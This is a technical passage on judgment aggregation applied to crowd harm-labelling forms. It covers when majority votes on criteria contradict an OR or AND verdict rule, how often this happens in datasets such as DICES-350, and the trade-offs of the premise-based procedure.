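Later theorems cover any set of linked yes/no questions. They use *minimally inconsistent sets*, which are sets of answers that no rater can consistently give together but that become consistent if any one answer is dropped. Under an OR rule with two criteria, "not biased", "not misinformation" and "harmful" form such a set. "Biased" and "not harmful" form another, with only two members.

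As List explains in his review, majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when some minimally inconsistent set has three or more members. An OR rule with $m$ criteria creates a minimally inconsistent set with $m+1$ members, a "no" to every criterion plus the verdict "harmful". Every form with two or more criteria and a fixed OR rule can therefore produce contradictory majority labels. The same is true with a fixed AND rule.

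The theorems also show which other procedures remain. Some theorems replace systematicity with *independence*, under which each label must still depend only on the votes on that question, but different questions can have different thresholds. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved versions which assume that an additional vote for a winning answer can't make it lose. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and independently Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, proved versions without that assumption. All the results below require universal domain, complete and consistent output, and at least three raters.

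| Links between the questions | Further conditions on the procedure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimally inconsistent set has three or more members | Systematicity; extra support never hurts | One rater's answers always become the labels |
| The same, and parity voting fails | Systematicity | One rater's answers, or their exact opposites, always become the labels |
| Every answer can force every other through a chain of steps | Independence; unanimous answers stand; extra support never hurts | One rater's answers always become the labels |
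| The same, and parity voting fails | Independence; unanimous answers stand | One rater's answers always become the labels |

*Parity voting* labels a question "yes" if an odd number of raters said "yes". On some forms, this prevents contradictory labels. Suppose a form asks whether reply A is harmful, whether reply B is harmful, and whether the two deserve the same label. A consistent rater gives either one or three "yes" answers, so an odd number of consistent raters gives an odd total. The number of "yes" labels is then also odd, which makes the labels consistent. No developer would use parity voting, because a second "yes" vote can turn a "yes" label into "no". It can also produce contradictory labels on AND and OR forms.

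On an ordinary harm form, then, the only method that satisfies systematicity is a dictatorship, in which one rater's answers always become the labels. Copying the opposite of one rater's answers would break the decision rule. Independence is slightly less restrictive. Under a fixed OR rule, a "yes" can force another "yes" but never a "no", so the answers do not all force one another and the last two rows of the table do not apply.

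List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, report which procedures avoid contradictory labels when a fixed rule determines the verdict from the criteria. If extra support never hurts an answer and unanimous answers stand, every such procedure that decides each question separately is an *oligarchy*. A fixed group of raters decides, and each question has a default answer that wins unless the whole group rejects it. If the group is the entire panel and the default is always "yes", one flag is enough. This policy is always consistent with an OR rule, because some rater calls the item harmful exactly when some rater has ticked a criterion. For an AND rule, the matching policy requires a unanimous "yes" on every question.

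The one-flag policy treats raters equally but breaks systematicity, since one vote for "harmful" outweighs any number of votes against. It is also sensitive to mistaken flags. If each of five raters independently flags 5% of harmless items, the panel flags about 23% of them.

Nehama shows that, for an AND rule with two criteria, accepting very rare contradictions doesn't give a developer better procedures. A procedure that is consistent and independent on all but a tiny share of profiles, and that answers "yes" to each criterion reasonably often, must agree with some oligarchy on most profiles. The share of exceptions the theorem covers shrinks with the square of the number of raters. Nehama assumes that raters answer independently and that every consistent set of answers is equally likely, which he calls "certainly unrealistic". Raters who read the same text usually agree far more than these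 assumptions imply, so majority voting may produce few contradictions in practice even though it produces many on random profiles.

### When raters reject the decision rule

Raters who give direct verdicts may not accept the decision rule. In the earlier mild joke example, five raters ticked "unfair bias", but three of them called the reply safe. If the form had also asked whether the OR rule holds for this reply, those three would have answered "no". The majority labels would then be "biased", "safe" and "the rule does not hold", which are consistent.

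Asking about the rule does not remove the discursive dilemma, though. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) adds the rule to the court case as a fourth question. All three judges accept the rule, and the majority answers still conflict.

Letting raters vote on the rule also eliminates oligarchies. When they vote on both criteria, the rule, and the verdict, every answer can force every other through a chain of steps. Dokow and Holzman's result then leaves only dictatorship, where one rater decides every answer. Two sets of rater answers show how the one-flag policy fails.

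| | Unfair bias? | Misinformation? | Harmful? | Does the OR rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: Rater 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Reply A: Rater 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Reply A: Rater 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| Reply A: labels | yes | no | no | has to be "no" |
| Reply B: Rater 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Reply B: Rater 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reply B: Rater 3 | no | no | no | yes |
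| Reply B: labels | yes | no | yes | has to be "yes" |

Rater 1 rejects the rule for both replies, and the other two raters accept it. Both replies get identical votes in the last column but need opposite labels to be consistent, so no procedure that uses only those votes can produce both labels.

Whether a form can produce contradictory labels depends largely on what it means to reject a rule. In the table, raters reject a rule when their own answers about this reply break it. But a rater may mean something more general, for instance that bias would not make a reply harmful, whether or not this reply is biased. List and Puppe describe work by Franz Dietrich in which this everyday reading allows more procedures. Suppose a form asks whether the reply is biased, whether bias makes a reply harmful, and whether this reply is harmful. A developer could decide the last question by majority and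 label each of the others "yes" only if at least three quarters of the raters say so. The only forbidden combination is "biased", "bias makes a reply harmful" and "not harmful". Those three labels would need the support of at least 3/4, at least 3/4 and more than 1/2 of the raters. These shares add up to more than 2, so at least one rater would have to hold all three views, which no consistent rater does.

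A question about the rule is useful mainly for descriptive annotation, since a prescriptive policy already settles the answer.

### Forms on which majority voting is safe

A form that asks only for a yes/no verdict can't produce contradictory majority labels, because there is no second label for the verdict to contradict. In their comparison of judgments and preferences, List and Pettit cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a similar set of conditions for a choice between two options. A form with one criterion and a verdict is also safe, because the verdict only repeats the criterion.

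Majority voting also cannot produce contradictory labels when no rule links the questions. For example, a developer may train one classifier for bias and another for misinformation without deriving an overall verdict, so any combination of labels is acceptable. Contradictions can appear only when somebody adds an overall verdict and expects it to match the other labels.

Some linked questions are safe too. Grandi shows that with an odd number of raters, majority voting never produces a contradiction if and only if the form's constraints can be rewritten as a list of "or" statements with at most two answers each. For example, a form might require each rater to answer "not biased" or "harmful" (or both). The majority labels could break this constraint only if one majority answered "biased" and another answered "not harmful". Any two majorities share at least one rater, so that rater would have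 broken the constraint too.

An OR rule consists of two claims, and only the first passes this test. The first claim is that any ticked criterion makes the item harmful. It splits into statements with two answers each, such as "not biased, or harmful". *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) gives a parallel example in which a team that uses either of two software tools must buy the whole package. The second claim is that every harmful item meets at least one criterion. With two criteria, this becomes "not harmful, or biased, or misinformation", which has three answers and can't be shortened.

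A developer can therefore make an OR form safe by dropping the second claim and letting raters call a reply harmful for reasons not on the list. In the earlier driving-advice example, each of three raters ticked a different criterion, so the majority labels were "no" on every criterion and "harmful" overall. Without the second claim, those labels would break no rule, though an auditor may still dislike a harmful label without a stated reason. Adding an "other" box does not solve this, because requiring a tick for every harmful verdict would restore the second claim.

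An AND rule reverses the safe direction. The claim that a harmful item must meet each criterion passes the test, but the claim that an item is harmful if it meets all of them fails.

Rules for filling in the form are also constraints. Suppose each rater must tick exactly one of three harm categories, and three raters each tick a different one. The majority answer is then "no" for every category, which breaks the rule that one must be ticked.

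Grandi's proof includes a method for building a contradictory profile. It starts from a minimally inconsistent set of at least three answers and picks three of them. Each of three raters changes a different one of these three answers, keeps the rest of the set, and answers any remaining questions consistently. At least two raters then support each answer in the original set, so the majority answers are inconsistent. For an OR rule with two criteria, the method produces the pattern from the criminal appeal, in which one rater ticks only the first criterion, one ticks only the second, and one ticks neither.

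The proof also makes a brute-force check possible. Software can list every valid way to fill in the form and test whether the majority answers from each group of three also make a valid completed form. If every group passes, no larger odd panel can produce a contradiction. For a form with five criteria and an OR rule, there are 32 valid ways to fill it in and 4,960 groups of three, so the check takes almost no time.

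Panels with an even number of raters need a separate check because their votes can tie. Suppose a form requires each rater to tick exactly one of two boxes, "safe" or "harmful". If four raters split evenly and a label needs more than half the votes, the panel assigns neither label, even though the form requires one.

### Raters who fall into one order

A form that fails these tests may still give consistent labels on a particular item. List proved in 2002 that this happens whenever the raters satisfy *unidimensional alignment*, which means that they can be placed in a single order where, for every question, including the verdict, everyone who answers "yes" is on one side of everyone who answers "no".

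In this example, five raters stand in order of strictness and judge a reply under an OR rule.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitates harm? | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Unfair bias? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Misinformation? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Harmful (OR rule)? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

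The majority column matches the answers of Rater 3, who is in the middle of the line. On each question, the raters who give the majority answer form an unbroken group that starts at one end of the line, and a group of three or more out of five must include the middle rater. The middle rater therefore agrees with every majority, and since this rater's form is consistent, the majority labels are too. With an even number of raters, the majority labels are the answers that the two middle raters share, and any question on which those two disagree is a tie.

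List interprets the line as a shared dimension, such as liberal to conservative, on which each question has its own threshold. For harm ratings, strictness is a plausible dimension. The thresholds in the table suggest that this panel calls a reply biased more readily than it says a reply facilitates harm.

Raters who share a dimension can still produce contradictory labels if those at opposite ends flag different criteria. Suppose five raters are ordered by their politics. The two on the left flag a reply for bias, the two on the right flag it for misinformation, and the one in the middle flags nothing. The "yes" answers to each criterion come from one end, but the "harmful" verdicts come from both. Four of the five raters call the reply harmful, yet neither criterion has a majority, so the majority labels contradict the OR rule.

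Alignment is sufficient for consistent majority labels, but not necessary. List's review describes a weaker condition called *value restriction*, which requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two answers that no rater gives together. An OR form meets this condition if everyone who calls the reply harmful ticks "unfair bias", whatever else they tick. If a majority calls the reply harmful, a majority then also ticks "unfair bias".

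Both conditions describe the ratings, so a developer can check them only after the ratings come in. List and Pettit mention discussion as one way to bring a group's views into alignment, but raters who work separately can't discuss their judgments. Clear guidelines might have a similar effect, though greater agreement doesn't guarantee alignment.

### Whether the conditions suit a labelling pipeline

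List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", and it is hard to dispute as a software requirement, because aggregation code must handle every valid profile. But it is too pessimistic as a prediction, because it gives equal weight to profiles that never occur and profiles that occur every day.

Treating all raters equally (anonymity) suits interchangeable crowdworkers, but many teams would reasonably give a trained expert the final decision on disputed items. This resembles List and Pettit's suggestion of appointing someone to resolve a paradox when it arises. Weighting raters by reliability also breaks anonymity, but a weighted majority on an AND or OR form can still produce contradictory labels unless one rater outweighs all the others combined.

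A team can leave some items unresolved and send them for review, though a complete set of labels is convenient. Consistency matters if the team stores labels for both the criteria and the verdict, or if it has to explain a verdict by citing criteria. If the team keeps only one overall label per item, the stored data can't contain a contradiction, but the team still has to choose between the premise-based and the conclusion-based label.

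Systematicity is the least convincing condition, and List and Pettit describe it as demanding. A developer may sensibly act on a single vote for "gives instructions for self-harm" but require a majority for "unfair bias". Missing a harmful reply may also be worse than flagging a harmless one, which is a reason to treat "yes" and "no" differently. But different thresholds alone won't give the developer much freedom, because the theorem on oligarchies already allows for them.

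Whether to keep independence is harder to decide. It is attractive for the criteria because anyone can check the bias label by counting the votes on bias. It also helps protect against strategic answers. List's review cites a proof that raters can never gain by misreporting if and only if the procedure is independent and extra votes for an answer never make it lose. This protection matters more for volunteers with strong political views than for crowdworkers who never learn the final label. Independence is difficult to justify for the verdict. The decision rule defines the verdict in terms of the criteria, so it seems odd to forbid the procedure from using the votes on them. List and Puppe note that critics have raised this objection to independence in general.

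Dietrich and List suggest reading such theorems as a guide to which conditions to relax. For most harm forms, independence of the verdict looks like the first condition to relax. The premise-based procedure relaxes it, and other rules relax different conditions.

### A checklist for a new form

1. Write down every constraint on a valid form, including instructions such as "tick exactly one box". State whether each link between the criteria and the verdict runs in one direction or both.
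2. Run the brute-force check on groups of three valid forms. If all of them pass, majority voting is safe for any odd panel.
3. If a group fails, feed its answers to the aggregation code and look at which labels it stores.
4. If raters give direct verdicts, decide whether they may reject the decision rule and how to record it when they do.
5. For an even number of raters, choose a way to break ties and test it on evenly split panels.

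## Measuring how often the contradiction occurs in a dataset

Any form with a fixed OR rule can produce contradictory majority labels. How often it does depends on how many raters flag each criterion and on whether the same raters flag several. A developer cannot determine the frequency from the form alone, but can count the contradictions directly if they have kept every rater's answers.

### The audit

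The audit needs a table with a row for each rater-item pair and a column for each criterion, because majority labels alone are not enough. For example, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, takes the majority of three annotators for each post and category. With only those majorities, one could compute a premise-based label but not a conclusion-based one.

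1. Compute each rater's verdict from that rater's own criteria, even if the raters also gave direct verdicts.
2. Compute the premise-based and the conclusion-based label for every item, with a threshold of more than half for both.
3. Count the items on which the two labels differ. Divide the count by the number of items, and then by the number of items whose conclusion-based label is "harmful".
4. Draw random panels of three, four and five raters for each item, repeat the second and third steps on them, and average the results.

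The second division matters when most items are harmless. Suppose 50 of a dataset's 1,000 items have a conclusion-based label of "harmful", and 20 of those 50 are contradictory. The contradictory items are only 2% of the dataset, but the premise-based procedure would lose 40% of the harmful labels.

Under an OR rule, any item that is harmful under the premise-based procedure is also harmful under the conclusion-based one. The number of contradictions is therefore the number of harmful labels under the conclusion-based procedure minus the number under the premise-based one. Comparing the labels item by item is still worthwhile, because an item labeled harmful only under the premise-based procedure points to a bug.

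The random panels show what would have happened with a normal budget. Aroyo and colleagues give this kind of resampling as one reason for collecting so many ratings per conversation. With 104 raters, there are 182,104 possible panels of three for each item, so software can try them all. There are nearly 92 million panels of five, so a random sample is more practical. A panel of four can tie, and two flags out of four do not meet a threshold of more than half.

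Drawing more panels does not make up for a small number of items. If an audit of 350 items finds contradictions on 10% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, however many panels the software draws.

The auditor also has to decide how to treat "unsure" answers. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), which uses five annotators, leaves out examples whose majority answer is "uncertain" and examples with no unique majority. This is reasonable for measuring agreement, but in this audit it would probably remove many of the borderline items on which contradictions occur. The auditor could instead keep every item and run the audit twice, counting "unsure" first as "no" and then as "yes". The second run may find more contradictions or fewer, because the extra "yes" answers can give the verdict a "yes" majority and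 create a contradiction, or give a criterion a "yes" majority and remove one.

### What to expect if flags are independent

The share of raters with a "harmful" verdict is at least the largest share who flag any single criterion and at most the sum of the shares for all criteria. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the flags overlap. The simplest assumption is that flags are independent, so a rater who flags one criterion is no more or less likely to flag another.

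Suppose each rater flags each of $m$ criteria with probability $p$. The probability that a rater flags nothing is $(1-p)^m$, so the probability of a "harmful" verdict is

$$V = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

In a very large panel, the shares match these probabilities. A contradiction then appears when $V$ is above one half and $p$ is below it, which means

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/m} < p < \tfrac12.$$

With three criteria, the lower limit is about 20.6%. With 16 it is about 4.2%, so a form with many criteria can produce a majority for "harmful" even if, for each criterion, at least 95% of raters say it isn't met.

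Small panels need one more step, because chance affects who is on them. Let $B(x)$ be the probability that more than half of the panel answers "yes" when each rater does so with probability $x$. For five raters,

$$B(x) = 10x^3(1-x)^2+5x^4(1-x)+x^5.$$

The conclusion-based label is "harmful" with probability $B(V)$. The premise-based label is "harmful" if at least one criterion gets a majority, which has probability $1-(1-B(p))^m$. The probability of a contradiction is the difference:

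$$B(V)-\left[1-(1-B(p))^m\right].$$

If five raters each flag each of 16 criteria with probability 0.05, a given rater reaches a "harmful" verdict with probability 0.56, and a majority of the panel does so with probability 0.611. The probability that three or more raters flag a given criterion is only 0.0012, and the probability that this happens for at least one of the 16 is 0.018. The two labels therefore differ on about 59% of items.

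The same formula gives the following rates for other panels and other flagging probabilities, again with 16 criteria.

| Probability of each flag | 3 raters | 5 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 3% | 29% | 29% | 1% |
| 5% | 48% | 59% | 89% |

Adding raters makes contradictions less common when the flagging probability is below the 4.2% limit and more common when it is above. At 3%, a pool of 101 raters would almost never produce a contradiction, but a developer who hired only three or five of them would see one on more than a quarter of items.

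A contradiction in the full pool may also not appear in a small panel. If a different 20% of a large pool flags each of three criteria, the pool contradicts itself, but only 34% of random panels of three, and 51% of panels of five, would show the contradiction. If the shares were 10%, the pool would call the item safe without contradiction, but about 13% of panels of three would still produce one by chance. An auditor should therefore report separate rates for the full pool and for small panels, since neither rate can substitute for the other.

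### Why correlated flags lower the figure

In real data, flags for different criteria are rarely independent. A racist insult may count as both insensitive content and bias, and some raters flag more of everything. Both effects concentrate the flags on fewer raters. If the share of raters who flag each criterion stays the same, fewer raters then reach a "harmful" verdict, so a contradiction is less likely.

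Suppose a quarter of raters flag each of three criteria. If the flags are independent, 58% of raters flag at least one criterion and so judge the item "harmful". A large panel then contradicts itself, because the majority verdict is "harmful" but no majority flags any criterion. If the same quarter flags all three criteria, only 25% of raters judge the item "harmful", and both procedures label it "safe".

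The contradiction rate also depends on how much raters differ in strictness. In the example with five raters and 16 criteria, suppose half of the rater pool is strict and flags each criterion with probability 0.09, while the other half is lenient and flags each with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.05, but the contradiction rate for panels of five drops from 59% to about 41%. In a very large panel the contradiction disappears, because only 46% of raters now judge the item harmful, which is less than a majority.

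Raters also tend to agree because they are reading the same text. If a criterion has an average flag rate of 5% across a dataset, every rater may have flagged it on the same one item in twenty, and no rater on the rest. Majority labels would then contain no contradictions, so putting dataset averages into the formula can greatly overstate the number of contradictions.

Some forms have the opposite effect. If raters are told to tick only the main problem, nobody ticks two boxes, so the share of raters with a "harmful" verdict equals the sum of the shares for each criterion. If 20% of raters tick each of three criteria, that sum is 60%, compared with 49% if the flags were independent.

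An auditor can measure the effect of overlap by randomly shuffling each item's answers among its raters, separately for each criterion. This keeps the number of flags per criterion but breaks the link between each rater's answers on different criteria. If the real data have far fewer contradictions than the shuffled data, overlapping flags are preventing them. If the two counts are close, contradictions occur about as often as the independence formula would predict from each item's own flag rates.

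### List's probabilities

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the probabilities of collective inconsistency without assuming that a rater's answers to different criteria are independent. He assumes only that raters answer independently of one another and that any given set of answers is equally likely to come from each rater. With two criteria, a rater can give four possible sets of answers by flagging both criteria, only the first, only the second, or neither.

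With three raters and an OR rule, the contradiction occurs only when one rater flags only the first criterion, one flags only the second, and one flags neither, as in the criminal appeal. Three raters can give these answers in six ways, so the probability of a contradiction is six times the product of the probabilities of the three sets of answers. If a rater's four possible sets of answers are equally likely, that gives $6 \times 0.25^3$, or about 9%. The maximum is about 22%, when nobody flags both criteria and the other three sets are equally likely.

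List also calculated the figures for larger panels. In the cases below, raters are as likely to flag only the first criterion as only the second.

| Flag both | Flag only the first | Flag only the second | Flag neither | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,501 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 11% | 20% | 20% | 49% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 78% |
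| 9% | 20% | 20% | 51% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 22% |
| 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 22% | 62% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The probabilities of a contradiction in the second and third rows are nearly the same for three raters but diverge as the panel grows. In the second row, 51% of the population would call the item harmful, and in the third only 49% would. A larger panel's majorities are more likely to match those of the population, so the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 if the population's majorities contradict each other and 0 if they are consistent with no ties. In the first row, the population is exactly tied on each criterion, and the probability approaches 25%.

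List then assumes that each criterion has a correct answer and that raters judge the criteria independently, each with a better than even chance of being right. If an item really meets at least one criterion, a large panel will recognise this and the labels will be consistent. If it meets none of two criteria, a large panel is almost certain to contradict itself when each rater is right less than 71% of the time on each criterion, and almost certain not to when each is right more often than that. For $m$ criteria the threshold is the $m$-th root of one half. For a form with 16 criteria this is about 96%, which matches the earlier 4.2% limit, here applied to the rate of false flags on each criterion.

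List concludes that the paradox is "not implausible at all", since middling competence seems common. Whether this also applies to harm labels depends on the text being rated. Raters probably wrongly flag far fewer than 4% of recipes and weather reports, but they could exceed that rate on many replies in conversations written to provoke a chatbot. List also warns that his results on competence depend heavily on assuming independence. For example, contradictions never occur if a rater who is right about one criterion is always right about the other.

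*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) extends the analysis to any number of criteria, any decision rule and any thresholds, and allows the probabilities to differ from rater to rater. When raters share the same probabilities, every set of answers is possible, and an OR rule combines two or more criteria, the probability of a contradiction either shrinks exponentially as the panel grows or stays above some fixed level, so hiring more raters does not always solve the problem.

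*Empirical Evaluation of Collective Rationality for Quota Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, by Gieske, van der Pol and Endriss, reports simulations that look more reassuring. Each simulated agent tries to report a correct set of answers, makes random mistakes, and starts again if its answers break the form's rules. In one experiment, ten agents filled in a form with four boxes and had to tick at least one. Across 50,000 runs, accepting every box that at least half of the agents ticked almost always gave a valid result, even when the agents answered at random.

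This result probably doesn't transfer to harm forms. An agent that answered at random had a 53% chance of ticking each box, so at least one box nearly always got enough votes. Raters on a harm form leave most boxes empty. Gieske and colleagues found that valid results became rarer as they raised the number of votes a box needed, and a criterion that few raters flag is similarly unlikely to reach a majority.

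### Google's DICES-350

DICES-350, the smaller of the two DICES collections, suits this audit well because every rater judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues took the conversations from a corpus of about 8,000. They recruited 123 raters and kept 104, removing 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating.

The paper lists 16 safety criteria, but TensorFlow's *The Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES) dataset*, a catalogue page for users of Google's machine-learning library, lists 19 columns for answers to safety questions. The extra three are "other" boxes for harmful content, bias and policy violations. A "yes" in any of the 19 columns makes a rater's overall rating unsafe, so an auditor who used only the paper's 16 would find unsafe ratings with no matching criterion. The public version also has 43,050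 rows, because it includes the 19 raters the researchers removed.

The auditor can treat the 19 questions as the criteria, or group them into the form's five broad categories. Grouping can only reduce the number of contradictions, because it combines raters who object on different questions in the same category, and together they may form a majority. If 30% of raters object to profanity and a different 30% to medical advice, neither question has a majority, but the category of harmful content does, with 60%. The auditor should report which level they used.

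Careless clicks matter more on a form this long. If a rater has an independent 1% chance of wrongly ticking each of 19 boxes, they will rate about 17% of harmless conversations unsafe. These errors are scattered across the boxes, so they add unsafe ratings without giving any criterion a majority. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error and poor task design. The dataset records how long each rating took, so an auditor could remove the fastest ones and rerun the count.

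The published totals, in which 33% of the ratings are unsafe, are a poor guide to how many contradictions the audit would find. There would be none if every rater called the same third of the conversations unsafe, always for the same reason, and no rater called the others unsafe. Contradictions could occur in at most about two thirds of conversations, because each one requires more than half of the raters to say "unsafe" and the average is 33%.

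### Why expert disagreement does not measure the paradox

DICES-350 also has a safety label from a trust and safety expert for every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues report that this label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%.

The 34% compares the judgments of different people, whereas the audit compares two ways of counting the same people's answers, so the 34% is not a rate of contradictions. If 90 of the 104 raters found nothing wrong with a reply and the expert called it unsafe, the crowd's two labels would both be "safe", and the audit would not count the item. The expert may also agree with a crowd majority for "unsafe" on an item where no criterion has a majority. The audit would count that item, although it adds nothing to the 34%.

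If a developer switched the crowd's labels from the conclusion-based to the premise-based procedure, the 30% could not fall and the 4% could not rise.

The expert labels may also narrow the range of possible contradictions. Aroyo and colleagues say they sampled safe and unsafe conversations evenly. If the experts called half of the 350 conversations unsafe, the crowd's majority agreed with them that about 20% of all conversations were unsafe, and called another 4% unsafe that the experts had called safe. Contradictions can occur only where the majority says "unsafe", so they could affect at most about 24% of the collection. This limit is rough because the sampling used a mixture of expert and crowd labels.

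### Published counts

There appears to be no published count of such contradictions for either DICES collection or any similar dataset of harm labels. Liu and Xia wrote in 2021 that a lack of datasets had held back empirical work, because many of the classic applications involve rare, private and high-stakes decisions. DICES provides the data needed for harm labels, and counting the contradictions would take little more than a short script.

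The best-known count is of US Supreme Court decisions. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, defines a paradox as a decision in which a majority of the justices supports the judgment but a majority rejects each possible rationale for it. This is the pattern that an OR rule produces. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, Hitt searched the cases from 1946 to 2010 for decisions that had no majority opinion and had either an unusual coalition of justices or several legal issues. He found 155 candidates and, after reading them, counted 146 as paradoxes.

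That number can't serve as an estimate for harm labels, because nine justices discuss a case and write opinions, while crowdworkers tick boxes alone. The Court also chooses difficult cases. The count depends on the search filters too. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports five cases of one particular kind of paradox in Hitt's list and 11 more from a broader search, at least two of which came after 2010. An audit of rating data needs no such filters, because every rater has answered every question.

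Their paper also describes a "fuzzy" dilemma, in which some judges are silent about a reason, so no majority accepts or rejects it. Rating forms with an "unsure" option can produce the same situation. An auditor could count these items separately, because a rater who rejects a criterion gives different evidence from one who cannot decide.

Another near example is the 1990 California vote on three environmental propositions, which List cites from a 1997 study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those sampled had voted for that exact combination. This was not a contradiction, because there was no separate vote on the combination. It would have been one if voters had also been asked whether they wanted that combination and most had answered in line with their separate votes.

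## Taking the majority on each criterion and deriving the verdict

An audit shows how many labels depend on the choice between the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedure, but not which procedure to use. The premise-based procedure guarantees that an item's labels obey the decision rule, but it can overrule a unanimous verdict. Its verdicts also depend on how the form divides up the criteria, and it gives some raters a reason to misreport.

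### The procedure

Software takes the majority on each criterion, applies the decision rule to the results to derive the verdict, and stores the criterion labels with the verdict.

The procedure does not use any overall verdicts the raters gave. It works with every decision rule that assigns a verdict to each combination of answers, including mixtures of AND and OR. For example, the earlier guideline counts a text as hate speech if it threatens violence, or if it both targets a protected group and is demeaning. Five raters apply this guideline to Post A.

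| Post A | Threatens violence? | Targets a protected group? | Is demeaning? | Rater's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes | hate speech |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | yes | hate speech |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no | not hate speech |
| Rater 4 | no | yes | no | not hate speech |
| Rater 5 | no | no | yes | not hate speech |
| Votes for "yes" or "hate speech" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
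| Premise-based label | no | yes | yes | hate speech |

In the stored record, the post contains no threat, targets a protected group and is demeaning, and is therefore labeled hate speech, although only two of the five raters would have called it that.

### Labels that come with reasons

The main argument for the procedure comes from Philip Pettit, who holds that a group should decide its reasons together and then accept what follows from them. In a 2007 article on strategic voting, Dietrich and List report that Pettit calls this "collectivized" reasoning, and they connect it with deliberative democracy, the view that public decisions should rest on reasons the public has accepted. A platform that removes Post A can tell its author that a majority of reviewers found it demeaning and aimed at a protected group. Under the conclusion-based procedure, there may be no ground for removal that a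 majority accepted.

The procedure also treats like cases alike. Suppose the same panel judges Post B, and the votes for the three criteria are again one, four and three. This time, the three raters who find the post demeaning are all among the four who think it targets a protected group. Three of the five raters then call Post B hate speech, so the conclusion-based label is "hate speech" for Post B and "not hate speech" for Post A, although the panel's findings on each criterion were identical. The premise-based label is "hate speech" for both. Someone who cares mainly about the raters' verdicts could reply that the posts are not alike, since a majority called only one of them hate speech. But an author comparing the two records would find it hard to see the difference.

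Consistent labels are useful in training too. A team can train one classifier per criterion and use ordinary code to derive the verdict, and the training data will never contradict the rule in that code.

If the rating form records an answer for each criterion, the developer can change the policy without collecting new ratings. Recomputing a conclusion-based label requires every rater's answer on every criterion. The premise-based procedure requires only the majority answer on each criterion, so people who receive a dataset without the individual ratings can still apply their own rule to it.

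Dietrich and List also mention the argument that the procedure reaches the right verdict more often, but whether it does depends on how competent and independent the raters are.

### When every rater disagrees with the label

In the driving-advice example, three raters each ticked a different criterion under an OR rule. All three called the reply harmful, but the premise-based label was "safe". Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, examines how far a group can avoid such results. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, which requires a group to choose one option over another if every member prefers the first.

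With an OR rule, the outcome depends on how many flags each criterion needs. Let $n$ be the number of raters and let criterion $k$ get the label "yes" once at least $t_k$ raters flag it. If all the raters think the reply is harmful, each of them flags at least one criterion. The label can still be "safe" if the flags are spread so thinly that every criterion stays at $t_k-1$ or below. There is room for all $n$ raters to do this only if those numbers add up to $n$ or more. A unanimous "harmful" verdict therefore always stands if and only if

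$$\sum_k (t_k-1) < n.$$

This is Nehring's condition, written in numbers of raters instead of shares. In a panel of five, a majority is three flags. With two criteria the sum is 4, so a unanimous verdict cannot be overruled, but with three the sum is 6 and that protection is lost. A developer can restore it by requiring fewer flags. The table shows the most flags a developer can require while keeping the protection, if every criterion has the same threshold.

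| Number of criteria | 3 raters | 5 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 51 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

When a form has at least as many criteria as the panel has raters, a shared threshold has to be a single flag. Lower thresholds also mislabel more harmless items. If five raters each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of three criteria, requiring three flags on a criterion mislabels 0.3% of harmless items, while requiring two mislabels 6.6%.

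An AND rule needs the opposite adjustment. To ensure the panel never calls an item harmful when every rater calls it safe, the developer must make each criterion harder to meet. With three criteria, each one needs the support of more than two thirds of the raters. Nehring shows that with three or more criteria, no set of thresholds protects unanimous verdicts under both an OR rule and an AND rule. A team that runs several policies through the same aggregation code should therefore set the thresholds separately for each policy.

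For some decision rules, no thresholds help. Suppose a reply counts as harmful if it meets at least two of four criteria. Three raters all flag the first criterion, and each also flags a different one of the other three. Every rater therefore calls the reply harmful, but only the first criterion has a majority, so the label is "safe". Nehring proves that under this rule, any procedure that decides each criterion separately overrules a unanimous verdict for some combination of ratings, unless one rater dictates the result. The proof assumes that a unanimous answer on a criterion stands and that extra support for an answer never makes it lose. The same result holds for any rule with five or more criteria in which no single criterion is necessary or sufficient for a "harmful" verdict, provided that meeting another criterion never changes a verdict from harmful to safe.

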